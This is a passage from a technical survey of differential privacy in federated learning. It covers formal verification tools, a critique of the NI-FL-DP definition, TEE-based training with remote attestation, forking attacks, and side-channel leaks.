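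For example, a client can report a bit and lie a third of the time using only fair coins. It flips two coins, lies on heads–tails, starts again on heads–heads and otherwise tells the truth. Each attempt ends in a lie with probability 1/4, in the truth with probability 1/2 and in a new attempt with probability 1/4. The expected number of attempts is 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3, so the client lies with probability 4/3 × 1/4 = 1/3 and tells the truth with probability 4/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A report of 1 is twice as likely if the bit is 1 as if it is 0, so ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. For larger programs, a matrix Q of the probabilities of moving between unfinished states replaces the 1/4 probability of a new attempt, and (I − Q)⁻¹ replaces 1/(1 − 1/4).

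The time for this calculation grows with the cube of the number of states, so it is impractical for a neural network in training, which has too many states to list. The calculation also requires a finite program, which excludes textbook Laplace noise because that noise can take any real value. The paper does not establish whether proofs about Laplace noise carry over to a computer's approximation of it. Its example program instead uses a truncated geometric distribution, a bounded, whole-number counterpart of Laplace noise.

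### Checking without a hand-made proof

A model checker automatically decides whether a property holds for a given model of a system. *Model checking differentially private properties* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to differential privacy. In an earlier conference version, Liu, Zhang and Wang introduced a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system can develop, that expresses privacy conditions. They gave an algorithm that checks such statements for Markov chains, in which chance alone determines each step. They also proved the problem undecidable for Markov decision processes, in which someone may choose between actions, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

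A federated protocol whose server follows fixed random rules is a Markov chain. With a malicious server it becomes a decision process, because the server chooses the models and the clients. The result doesn't rule out proving a particular protocol secure, for example with a family of relations, but developers can't expect a tool for this logic to handle every protocol with a malicious server.

Gaussian noise also makes verification harder because a computer can only approximate the probabilities involved. *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (2025) considers programs whose output probabilities a computer can approximate to any desired precision. For these programs, a search will eventually find a violation of (ε, δ)-differential privacy if there is one, and will eventually confirm the property if the program satisfies it with some margin.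 The search may never finish if the program meets the limit exactly. Designers often choose the smallest noise that meets a target, so they may have to verify the program for a slightly larger ε.

Other logics handle properties that compare runs, as both of these do. *HyperPCTL* (2018) lets one formula refer to several starting states and includes differential privacy among its example applications. Its algorithm checks formulas on Markov chains, but this problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of states a formula compares, so checking probably takes far more computation as that number grows. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) expresses probabilistic noninterference using probabilities conditioned on what an observer has seen, and formulas of this kind can be checked in polynomial time.

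### A definition for federated learning

None of these methods was designed for data spread over many clients. *Formalizing federated learning and differential privacy for GIS systems in IIIf* (Kammueller, Piras and colleagues, 2025) proposed a notion of differential privacy for that case. It used the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure framework (IIIf), in which a user of the proof assistant Isabelle describes an infrastructure, its actors and the policies they should follow. The example was a geographic information system that warns of extreme weather. Kammueller then extended the work to satellite swarms and added the cryptographic notion of an attacker's advantage. Kammueller's staff page at Middlesex University lists this extension among the papers of an IEEE conference in May 2026.

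In the extension, the property is called NI-FL-DP. A state consists of the full dataset, the clients, each client's part of the data and current gradient, and the current model. A state transition occurs when the system distributes the data to the clients, a client returns a gradient, or the server averages the gradients into a new model.

NI-FL-DP has four arguments, a start I, two states s₀ and s₁, and a number ε. It holds if the following is true. Whenever the system can reach both s₀ and s₁ from I, and the datasets in s₀ and s₁ differ in one element,

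P(a run from I reaches the model in s₀) ≤ e^ε × P(a run from I reaches the model in s₁).

A definition that joins the two properties is worth attempting because it would treat federated learning as a sequence of events, so it could in principle cover what happens between rounds as well as the final result. Isabelle checks every step of a proof, which would have been useful for the first published analysis of DP-FTRL, which did not account for clients that take part more than once. The framework can also already describe insiders and policies, which most privacy proofs leave out.

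The definition also comes with a decomposition theorem, which Kammueller presents as the distributed counterpart of unwinding. It reduces the property of the whole system to a condition on each client c:

P(a run reaches c's gradient in s₀) ≤ e^ε × P(a run reaches c's gradient in s₁)

whenever c's data in the two states differ in one element. If all clients meet this condition, the system satisfies NI-FL-DP with the same ε. In practice, the accompanying text recommends taking the largest ε of any client.

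### Two states with the same data

The printed definition doesn't achieve this. The Isabelle source files might contain conditions that the printed version omits, so the following analysis covers only the printed version.

Each of the three transitions copies the dataset into the next state, so every state reachable from I holds the same dataset as I. In particular, the datasets in s₀ and s₁ are equal.

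If "differ in one element" excludes equal datasets, the premise is never true. An implication with a false premise is always true, so every system satisfies NI-FL-DP for every ε, including one whose clients send the server their raw records. The decomposition theorem is then trivially true because its conclusion always holds. Isabelle would accept a proof of it, but that proof would not establish anything about any client.

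Tschantz and colleagues count equal datasets as neighbours. If NI-FL-DP did the same, it would compare two outcomes of runs on the same data. For example, with the three clients that hold 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, plain federated averaging moves from 0 to 0.5 in every run. Both models have probability 1, so the system satisfies NI-FL-DP with ε = 0, although it publishes the exact mean and the server sees every number.

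A system with enough noise for ordinary differential privacy also fails this test. Suppose the server adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the sum and rounds the result to one decimal place, which satisfies ordinary differential privacy with ε = 1. If the true sum is 1.5, the server is more than 20,000 times as likely to publish 1.5 as 11.5. This ratio grows without limit for larger published sums, so no finite ε satisfies NI-FL-DP.

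Both errors arise because NI-FL-DP compares the probabilities of two outcomes under one dataset, whereas differential privacy compares the probability of one set of outcomes under two datasets. The NI-FL-DP comparison measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible models, which has little to do with privacy.

The definition also covers only one pair of states in one order, whereas differential privacy covers every pair of neighbours in both orders. The text's argument that ε can't usefully be negative relies on swapping the datasets, but its inequality for the swapped case points the wrong way. The correct argument uses both orders. If p ≤ e^ε q and q ≤ e^ε p, then p ≤ e^(2ε) p, which is impossible for a negative ε unless p is 0.

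### Missing noise and a missing observer

No transition adds noise, so a client's gradient is a fixed function of its data and the current model, apart from choices such as the order of the batches. A correct definition would therefore usually give no finite ε, as with the exact sum of the clients' numbers. The transitions also don't determine the probabilities in the inequality, because the proof uses a Kripke structure, a graph that shows which states can follow which but not how likely each step is.

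This undermines one of the uses Kammueller proposes for the definition, which is to measure defences such as the two that Chang and Zhu describe, sparsification and pseudo-gradients. Sparsification sends only the largest entries of a gradient and involves no randomness, so it usually has no finite ε under ordinary differential privacy. Under the strict reading of NI-FL-DP, the premise is always false, so sparsification scores the same as any other defence or no defence.

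Attacks establish only lower bounds on ε. Measured values of ε therefore can't provide an empirical upper bound, although according to the text they do so in practice.

The inequality refers only to the current model, so even a corrected version would protect a client from an outsider who sees the model, but not from the server, which sees the gradients. The decomposition theorem includes the gradients in its condition on each client. If stated correctly, that condition would be more valuable than the theorem's conclusion, because it would limit what the server can learn from each client directly.

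### The largest ε or the sum

Taking the largest ε of any client is correct for a single round if only one client's data change, because the other clients' messages keep the same distribution and contribute nothing to the ratio. But the theorem's condition allows every client's data to differ, and then the losses add up.

Suppose three clients each hold a bit and report it truthfully with probability 0.731, so each has ε = 1. If all three bits are 1, the average report is 1 with probability 0.731³, or 0.391. If all three bits are 0, that probability is 0.269³, or 0.0195. The ratio is e³, or about 20, well above the 2.72 bound from the largest client ε alone. The group privacy bound applies here because three clients' records have changed.

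Averaging causes another difficulty if equal datasets count as neighbours. Suppose two clients each send a gradient of 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever their data, so each meets the condition with ε = 0. The average is 1.5 with probability 1/2, since two combinations produce it, and 1 with probability 1/4. NI-FL-DP with ε = 0 would require the probability of 1.5 to be no larger than that of 1, so the theorem is false under this reading. It fails because the condition concerns one gradient value per client, but several combinations of gradients can lead to the same model.

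### An advantage with an equals sign

The extension then connects ε to an attacker who tries to tell two datasets apart. The first step is a hardness assumption, modelled on those in cryptography, that an attacker who sees the current model finds it computationally hard to distinguish the runs that reach the model in s₀ from those that reach the model in s₁. This assumption fails if the two models are different numbers. For example, if the model is 0.5 in s₀ and 0.47 in s₁, the attacker always guesses correctly.

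Restating the assumption for runs on neighbouring datasets would avoid this, but cryptographers call two distributions hard to distinguish only if every feasible attacker has a negligible advantage. A system that met this standard for every client couldn't learn, for the same reason as under strict noninterference. The text also bases the hardness on the difficulty of recovering data from gradients, but for a fully connected layer that recovery can take a single division.

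The theorem on advantage reads

advantage = 1 − e^(−ε).

In its proof, this formula follows the statement that the advantage is 0 when ε is 0 and approaches 1 as ε grows. Many other formulas also meet those two conditions, including (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the tight upper bound when δ is 0. At ε = 1, the theorem gives 0.632 but the tight bound is 0.462, so no attacker can reach the theorem's value against a system that satisfies ε-differential privacy. The theorem's formula is the older, looser upper bound stated as an equality. No such equality can be right, because the advantage depends on the attacker, and one who always gives the same answer has an advantage of 0 whatever ε is.

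The theorem also gives the attacker's chance of guessing correctly as 1 − 1/(2e⁻¹), which equals −0.36 and so cannot be a probability. This is presumably a misprint for 1 − 1/(2e^ε), which follows from the previous line of the proof and gives 0.816 at ε = 1, where the true maximum is 0.731.

### The satellites

The case study is a fictional satellite application called Moniteo, loosely based on Swarm, a group of European Space Agency satellites that measure the Earth's magnetic field. Each Moniteo satellite stays above one region and records surface temperatures with an infrared camera. Together the satellites learn to predict the temperature at a given location. Some locations are secret, perhaps because they contain military sites.

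The factor e^ε limits a ratio of probabilities, not a difference between gradients. The case study treats it as a limit on the difference when it says the theorems imply that an attacker can't detect a sudden temperature rise at one location. For example, a satellite might fit a single mean, as the three clients do, to 100 readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If one reading rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the satellite's update rises by 0.006. Without noise, an attacker who knows the other 99 readings can calculate the new one exactly from the update.

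A satellite can safely leave out the reading from a secret location if it always does so. Its update then doesn't depend on the secret, which gives strict noninterference for that reading, but the model learns nothing from it. The case study also concludes that the satellite can safely leave the reading out when it measures a marked temperature change there. If it does so only after a change, however, the omission itself depends on the secret. Suppose the other 99 readings average 0.2 and the secret location normally reads 0.9. The update is normally 0.207 and falls to 0.2 when the satellite omits the reading, which reveals to the server that something happened there.

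### What a repaired version needs

The aim behind NI-FL-DP survives these objections, because each of them has a known remedy:

| Part of the definition | As printed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| What differs | Two states reached from one start | Two starts, I and I′, that differ in one protected unit of one client |
| What the inequality compares | The probabilities of two models | The probabilities of the same set of views |
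| Randomness | No noise, and probabilities not fixed by the transitions | A transition that clips and adds noise from a stated distribution |
| Observer | Anyone who sees the current model | A chosen set of parties, with every message they receive |
| Server's behaviour | Averages as instructed | Any strategy |
| Scope | One pair of states | Every pair of neighbouring starts, in both orders |
| Advantage | Equal to 1 − e^(−ε) | At most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) |

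The decomposition theorem can be saved too. Suppose for simplicity that the messages are rounded, so that each view v has a definite probability, and that the parties draw their random numbers independently. The probability of v is then a product:

P(v) = (server's factor) × (client 1's factor) × … × (client n's factor).

Each factor is the probability that one party sends its messages in v, given its own data and what it had received before sending each message. Changing client k's data changes only client k's factor. If that factor can change by a ratio of at most e^(εₖ) over the whole run, so can P(v), and the system satisfies differential privacy with the largest εₖ of any client. Within one client's factor, the privacy losses from different rounds add up.

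This reduction suits systems in which each client adds enough noise to protect itself. It is of little use for distributed differential privacy, where only the summed noise protects a client. A proof for such a system has to include the secure aggregation protocol and its computational assumptions.

Isabelle users could use the 2011 definition almost unchanged for the condition on a single client. The client is the automaton and the server is the examiner. The client's records are the data points, the models it receives are the queries, and its updates are the responses. The proof then needs a family of relations for the client's program.

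Suppose a client holds one number between 0 and 1, uses a step size of 1 and adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 1 to each update before rounding it. With that step size, the update before noise equals the client's number whatever model the server sends, so each response has ε = 1. If the client's program allows two responses, the states in which it holds 0.2 and 0.8 are related at level 2 before the first response, level 1 after it and level 0 after the second. Level 0 requires the two states to behave identically from then on, which they do because the client no longer answers. If the program does not limit the number of responses, the server can average any number of them, and no finite level relates the two states.

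## Enforcing the guarantee in a running system

A proved ε holds for a deployed system only if the code matches the proof and the operator runs that code no more often than the proof allows. If a proof covers two noisy responses at ε = 1 each but the client's software sends four, the total is ε = 4, not 2. The observer may also see things most proofs leave out, such as running times and message sizes, and these must not leak additional information.

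### Proofs about two runs

Experts make mistakes even in short privacy proofs. Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic* that researchers have published several faulty proofs for the sparse vector technique, a standard method. Code has similar problems, as the title of *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) indicates. If a library uses half the true sensitivity, it adds half the Laplace noise it should, and the true ε is twice the stated one.

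A computer can check such proofs. Barthe, Koepf and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy*, present CertiPriv, a framework for writing privacy proofs in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Programming Language Techniques for Differential Privacy*, explain its logic, which compares two runs of a program. Each statement has the form

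c₁ ∼⟨ε, δ⟩ c₂ : before ⇒ after.

If the memories of two runs satisfy the relation "before" at the start, they satisfy the relation "after" at the end, up to a privacy loss of ε and δ. To prove that a program is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the prover compares two copies of it, with "before" meaning that their datasets are neighbours and "after" meaning that their outputs are equal.

Rules for each kind of instruction build up the proof:

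- If both runs add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, one to the value e₁ and the other to e₂, the prover may treat the results as equal at a cost of |e₁ − e₂| × ε.
- The costs of successive instructions add up.
- At an "if", the prover must show that both runs take the same branch.
- A loop with at most n repetitions costs n times as much as one repetition.

The three clients' numbers are 2, 5 and 8 in one run and 2, 5 and 0 in the other, so the sums are 15 and 7. The numbers are in tenths because the logic uses whole-number noise. Laplace noise of scale 10 adds 0.1 to the privacy loss for each unit of difference between the sums, so the prover records a loss of 0.8 and may then treat the noisy sums as equal. Dividing them by three adds no loss, because equal inputs give equal outputs. The two runs would not really draw the same result, but any given result is at most e^0.8 times as likely in one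 run as in the other, which is the ratio of 2.2 found earlier for the same pair of datasets. If the program clips every number to between 0 and 10, the loss never exceeds 1. Without clipping, the sums could differ by any amount, so no fixed privacy budget would be enough.

With CertiPriv, Barthe, Koepf and colleagues gave the first machine-checked proofs for Laplace and Gaussian noise. They also verified streaming algorithms, including one that publishes running totals by adding noise to blocks of the data as well as to single entries, much as DP-FTRL does for model updates. The simple loop rule gives too loose a bound for this algorithm, but a more advanced rule gives 2ε when every entry is 0 or 1.

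### A verified library

CertiPriv handles programs in a simple language, but real privacy libraries pass functions as arguments and keep hidden variables, such as the remaining budget. Haselwarter and colleagues designed their logic, Clutch-DP, for such programs and proved all its rules sound in Rocq. The prover starts with ε "privacy credits" and spends some whenever the program adds noise. Credits can be divided between parts of the program, but each can be spent only once. They track how much privacy loss is still allowed, as do the levels in Tschantz and colleagues' unwinding method, where two states at level b may still add b to the privacy loss.

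The verified library includes two components that matter for a system with many releases. A privacy filter tracks the budget while the program runs. With a budget of 1, it allows a computation that uses 0.8 and then refuses one that would use 0.5. A cache stores each noisy answer and returns it if someone repeats the question, and the proof shows that repeats use no additional budget.

The proof of the filter assumes that the privacy loss declared for each computation is correct. Clutch-DP can also prove this for some kinds of noise, but it has no rules yet for Gaussian noise, advanced composition or amplification by sampling. It treats drawing Laplace noise as a single basic step, whereas a real system needs code to do this, and code that uses ordinary floating-point numbers has well-known privacy bugs. SampCert, a separate project, verified sampling code in the proof assistant Lean. The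 guarantee also ignores whether the program finishes. A program that runs forever on some datasets reveals something about the data, so the prover must rule this out separately.

Neither tool covers a whole federated protocol. Training with DP-FTRL uses Gaussian noise correlated over thousands of rounds, runs on several machines at once and may involve a server that deviates from the protocol. Clutch-DP can't yet describe concurrent programs, and Haselwarter and colleagues list distributed local differential privacy as future work. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues mention that an extension of a privacy type system has verified some concrete distributed protocols, but not model training.

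Verification tools can contain errors too. While working on their examples, Haselwarter and colleagues found a mistake in the Laplace rule of another tool, EasyCrypt, that a user had accidentally relied on in a published proof. EasyCrypt's users have to trust its privacy rules, whereas Clutch-DP's rules are themselves proved, so the proof of a false rule would have failed.

### From the phone to the training program

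Clients also need evidence that the server runs the program they were promised, and trusted execution environments (TEEs) can provide it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a TEE whose trusted boundary includes the processor chip but excludes the memory chips, attached devices and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. The chip encrypts whatever the protected program writes to memory. It can also sign a report that contains a hash, or fingerprint, of the code it loaded. Checking this report is called remote attestation.

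The system that Daly and colleagues published in September 2026 uses attestation to connect each phone's data to one program:

1. An engineer writes the training program in Python. An access policy contains the full text of the program and the hashes of the software that will execute it. The policy goes into a public log.
2. A key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs, creates encryption keys and publishes the public ones.
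3. A phone checks that the log lists both the key service's software and the policy. It then encrypts its training data with the public key, ties the upload to the policy and sends it.
4. After enough uploads have arrived, a TEE loads the program and proves to the key service which code it is running. The key service releases the decryption keys only if that code matches the policy.
5. This TEE distributes the work among others, whose code it checks in the same way. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases the results.

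In the older system, phones uploaded gradients instead of training data, and secure aggregation hid the individual gradients from the server.

The log prevents the operator from showing different policies to different phones. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the same key service. The keys also expire, and the key service deletes old ones, but it relies on the operator's clock to do this, so nobody can verify the deletion. But if the operator sets the clock far back, new keys appear to have expired, and phones refuse to use them. If the operator sets it far forward, new keys are not valid yet, and the service deletes the keys to earlier uploads.

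Attestation proves which program ran, but someone must still check that the program is private. One sample program in the paper, written to illustrate the programming interface, adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a running total. If one person's data can change the total by 1, the largest output can occur with one dataset but not with its neighbour, so no finite ε holds without a δ. The δ for a single release is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is far too large for millions of people. A phone would accept a policy with this program as readily as one with a sound program. Outsiders can spot the problem in the public log if they read it before the phones upload.

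### What the newer system gained

Daly and colleagues state their budgets in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). Its parameter ρ requires the Rényi bound of every order α to be at most αρ, so one release with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and sensitivity 1 has ρ = 1/(2σ²). With the conversion used earlier for Rényi differential privacy, the corresponding ε is

ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

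The paper compares the older and newer systems on English models for Gboard, with 6,500 phones in every round. The values of ε in this table come from the formula above with δ = 10⁻⁸, and the other values are from the paper.

| | Older system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds one phone joined, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between a phone's contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
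| ρ of the models in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| The same budgets as ε | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Training time of those models | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The reduction in noise comes from scheduling. In the older system, the server had to use whichever phones were available. The newer one collects all uploads first, then spaces out each phone's contributions as evenly as possible. With 11.8 million uploads, 5,000 rounds of 6,500 phones use each upload 2.75 times on average, so no phone needs to take part more than three times, which reduces the noise that DP-FTRL needs.

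The budget that is three times smaller in ρ is only about 1.8 times smaller in ε. For Gaussian noise, it lowers the limit on an attacker's advantage from 0.43 to 0.26, a clear improvement, although its ε of 4.2 is still fairly large.

In the live test, 3.5 million phones used each model. The newer system improved privacy and training time, while people's typing speed and the share of words they modified stayed about the same. It could have improved accuracy instead, since adding less noise at the same privacy budget gives a better model.

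The newer system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the older system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The newer one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The largest model trained this way so far has ten million weights, far fewer than current language models.

### Round 206

A long training run will sometimes crash and have to resume from a saved state. Daly and colleagues explain their rule with a run of 1,000 rounds that releases a model every ten rounds and saves its encrypted state after every round. If the program fails during round 206, it may restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

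If the program could restart from round 195, it would rerun rounds 196 to 200 with fresh noise and release a second version of the round-200 model. The operator could average the two versions to remove some of the noise. With the Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4 that gave ε = 1 in earlier examples, averaging two releases raises ε to about 1.5. After 100 faked crashes, averaging would reduce the standard deviation to 0.4 and raise the attacker's greatest advantage from 0.10 to 0.79.

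Restarting from round 203 is harmless because nobody outside the TEEs has seen a result from rounds 201 to 205. The program may compute round 204 twice, but only one version can affect the model it releases after round 210. Releasing a stored copy of the round-200 model again would also be safe, like repeating a cached answer in Clutch-DP. Recomputing that model with new noise and releasing the result would be unsafe.

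Reusing the old noise doesn't solve the problem if the operator can change the inputs. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator who runs an analysis once with a particular person's data and once without. With the three clients, the results might be 1.5 + r and 0.7 + r, where r is the same noise in both. Subtracting them gives exactly 0.8, whatever r was.

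The key service therefore has to enforce the rule. It stores a record of the saved state that belongs to the latest release, and a TEE can publish a new model only if it updates that record in the same step. The record is in the same replicated database as the decryption keys, so an operator who wipes the database to erase the record also loses the keys to the data.

### A server that copies the past

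This kind of attack works even better against DP-FTRL, because its noise is correlated across rounds. Suppose round 1 releases 0.8 + z₁, where z₁ is random noise. To cancel part of this noise in the running total, the program adds z₂ − ½z₁ in round 2. The server copies the program's state before round 2 and runs that round 10,000 times with fake clients that all send 0. Each run draws a new z₂ but uses the same −½z₁, so the average of the outputs is almost exactly −½z₁. The server can then remove z₁ from the first release and recover 0.8, even though the client that sent it did not take part in round 2.

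A simple TEE design is vulnerable to what Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, call a forking attack. The program must save its state outside the TEE to survive a crash. Encryption stops the server from reading the saved state, but the server can still copy it and start several programs from the same copy. If the program never saves its state, it must start over after a crash. A dishonest server can then pretend that the program has crashed, start a new run with the honest clients and secretly continue the old one with clients it controls. The privacy analysis would have to count both runs.

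In their solution, randomly chosen clients act as auditors. In every round, the TEE produces a signed summary of the state it has loaded, and the auditors sign this summary only if they haven't already signed the same one. The TEE finishes the round only if enough of them sign, and it chooses the auditors for the next round. A second program that starts from an old copy of the state produces a summary that the honest auditors have already signed, so they refuse to sign it again.

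If up to 10% of clients are corrupt and 10% drop out, 129 auditors per round are enough. The dishonest server could still get too many corrupt auditors by chance. Designers can make the probability of this very small, for example about 10⁻⁸, and Takagi and Hasegawa add it to δ. They proved that the protocol satisfies the view-based definition of differential privacy against an arbitrary server that sees all the protocol's messages. They also checked the basic version, in which no client cheats or drops out, with the Tamarin prover, a tool for verifying security protocols.

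To prevent forking, Google's key service keeps its record in several TEEs at once. Takagi and Hasegawa object that such systems need a lot of trusted code and can't recover if most of the machines fail. Google accepts that risk. A total failure makes the uploads unreadable, so data is lost without compromising privacy. Auditing by clients needs only one server and less trusted code, but phones have to respond in every round, which Google's two-stage design was meant to avoid.

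### Everything else the observer can see

So far the observer has seen only the releases. In reality the view also contains the time each step took, the sizes of messages and the list of clients that took part. Let Y be the noisy release and Z everything else in the view. Suppose Z depends on the clients' data x only through Y. In symbols, for some fixed function k,

Pr[Z = z | Y = y, x] = k(z | y) for all x.

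The probability of the whole view is then

Pr[Y = y, Z = z | x] = Pr[Y = y | x] × k(z | y).

Only the first factor depends on the data, and differential privacy limits how much that factor can change. An observer who saw only Y could sample a Z from k without looking at the data, so the whole view is post-processing of the release and has the same ε and δ.

Every channel other than the release must satisfy probabilistic noninterference. If two datasets lead to the same noisy output, observations of those channels must have the same distribution for both. Strict noninterference ruled out learning because it also applied to the model. A designer can require it of timing, network traffic and memory use because learning does not need those channels to carry information about the data.

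The noise must also be kept secret. Suppose the server publishes a noisy sum of 2. If the true sum is 1.5, the noise was 0.5, and if the true sum is 0.7, the noise was 1.3. If the noise generator takes longer to produce larger numbers, the operator could tell these cases apart by timing it, even though the published sum is the same.

The condition also has to hold throughout the run, not only at the end. Suppose the running time of round 207 depended on the model the program was about to release after round 210. The operator could crash the program whenever the timing suggested an unhelpful model, then restart it with new noise. The recovery rule allows such restarts and is safe only because the operator learns nothing about an unreleased result.

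Dropouts can also leak information. In the older run for the Japanese model, 6.5 million phones received work but never finished it. If phones with more text take longer and are interrupted more often, the list of phones that finished reveals something about how much people type. The newer system rarely has this problem because uploading takes much less time, but most of its available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data. An operator who can link an upload to a phone learns that the phone held suitable data, and noise in the model can't hide this. To hide it, phones without suitable data could send an empty encrypted message of the same size.

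The operator can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, so Daly and colleagues don't assume in their privacy analysis that this information is secret. If it were, they could claim amplification by sampling and prove a smaller ε with the same noise.

### Sparse updates and memory addresses

Sparsified updates, which contain only the largest entries and their positions in the model, are a good test of the condition. A TEE adds the entries to a running total and publishes the total with noise. Encryption hides the values, but the machine's operator may be able to see which memory addresses the program uses. If a client sends "0.8 at position 3", the program writes to the third address in the running total, which could reveal the position to the operator.

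The condition fails because the positions depend on the client's data and not on the noisy total. Two neighbouring datasets with different largest entries always produce different addresses, so no finite ε holds for the operator's view, however much noise the published model contains.

Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *OLIVE*, showed that an operator can use this information to guess which labels a client's data contain. Their attacker sees the addresses and the model in every round, and uses a labelled test dataset to learn which positions tend to be largest for each label. In one experiment, each client held images from two of 100 categories and sent 1.25% of its update. The attack identified the categories with an accuracy of about 90% or better.

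The remedy is an oblivious algorithm, whose memory accesses have (almost) the same distribution for any two inputs of the same length. This is noninterference where only the length may be released. In a model with four weights, a simple oblivious program would visit all four addresses for every value it receives. To add 0.8 to the third weight, it would add 0.8 at the third address and 0 at the others, using a processor instruction that picks between two numbers without a visible branch. Visiting every address for every value is slow for large models, so Kato and colleagues sort the entries in a way that also hides the data. Their method was more than ten times as fast as a general-purpose one and took a few seconds for a million weights.

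A language model raises the same issue, because the program looks up a row in a table for each word of the training text. Unless the lookup is oblivious, the memory addresses it accesses depend on the text. This matters more now that the TEE holds the training data and not just the updates.

### Side channels in Google's platform

Google's researchers have acknowledged this gap. Eichner and colleagues excluded side channels from their first design, and Cheu and colleagues list message lengths, timing and memory access patterns as channels the system does not yet protect. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) then demonstrated two leaks in the part of the platform that computes statistics. In that part, several TEEs each count some of the data and send encrypted counts to another TEE.

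The length of these messages can leak information. Suppose the program counts combinations of app and phone type, and the attacker has sent fake data for five apps on Android. If the targeted person reports Reddit on Android, the count for an existing group goes up and the message is 190 bytes long. If the person reports Reddit on iOS, the program adds a new group and the message is 217 bytes long. Anyone watching the network can tell the two cases apart, and adding noise to the final statistics doesn't prevent this.

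The other leak is through memory use. The table of groups grows when it reaches fixed sizes, so an attacker can fill it with fake data until one more group would trigger growth. If the machine then requests more memory, the targeted person must have reported something new.

One way to fix a channel is to make it constant, for example by padding all messages to the largest possible length. Bell-Clark and colleagues instead give the channel its own differential privacy guarantee, which requires less padding. They add random padding to each message, drawing its length from a Laplace distribution shifted so that it is almost never negative. If one person could change the message length by at most 27 bytes, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴ would require about 265 bytes of padding on average. This ε adds to that of the published statistics, since the observer sees both the message lengths and the statistics.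 Google's open-source library already includes this padding.

For the memory leak, they propose growing the table at a random point before it is full. Their method adapts AboveThreshold, an algorithm that reports when a count passes a noisy limit. Haselwarter and colleagues verified the standard version in Clutch-DP, but the adapted one uses half as much noise for each comparison and needs its own proof. Bell-Clark and colleagues leave four channels to future research: message timing, and the patterns in which a program reads data, fetches instructions and changes its memory. Until someone closes these, the proved budget covers what the system releases but not everything its operator could observe.

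### Should anyone trust the hardware?

Security researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) reports that early versions of AMD's technology left the processor's registers unencrypted, which let attackers read protected memory. Later versions fixed this, but the hypervisor could still watch up to 228 performance counters while a protected program ran. The chips also encrypted the same data at the same address identically each time, so an observer could see whether a value had changed. Newer chips can hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the problem remains on older chips and wherever the feature is switched off.

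Attacks on attestation are more serious, because the whole chain from the phone to the program depends on it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on a generation of AMD server processors that extracts the secret seed used to derive the key that signs attestation reports. Someone with that seed could sign a report for an unprotected machine, and the key service could not detect the forgery. Google's policies require a minimum firmware version, which helps against flaws that an update can repair but probably not against an attacker who already has the seed.

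Eichner and colleagues reply that their design divides trust between the chip's manufacturer and the operator. An attack needs both a flaw in the chip and an operator that exploits it deliberately or has been hacked. This is better than a server that people simply have to trust, but the two conditions are not independent, since the operator is best placed to exploit a flaw. Eichner and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as reading signals between the processor and its memory, because these need great skill and have no known remedy, although a company that owns the data centre has the access needed to carry them out.

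Secure aggregation doesn't depend on trusted hardware, but a server can defeat it with fake clients, and local noise greatly reduces accuracy. Eichner and colleagues suggest combining TEEs with secure multiparty computation, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

The move from uploading updates to uploading training data makes such a combination more urgent. If secure aggregation failed in the older system, the server saw gradients and might have been able to reconstruct what someone typed. If the TEEs fail in the newer system, the attacker gets the text itself for every upload whose key the service hasn't yet deleted.
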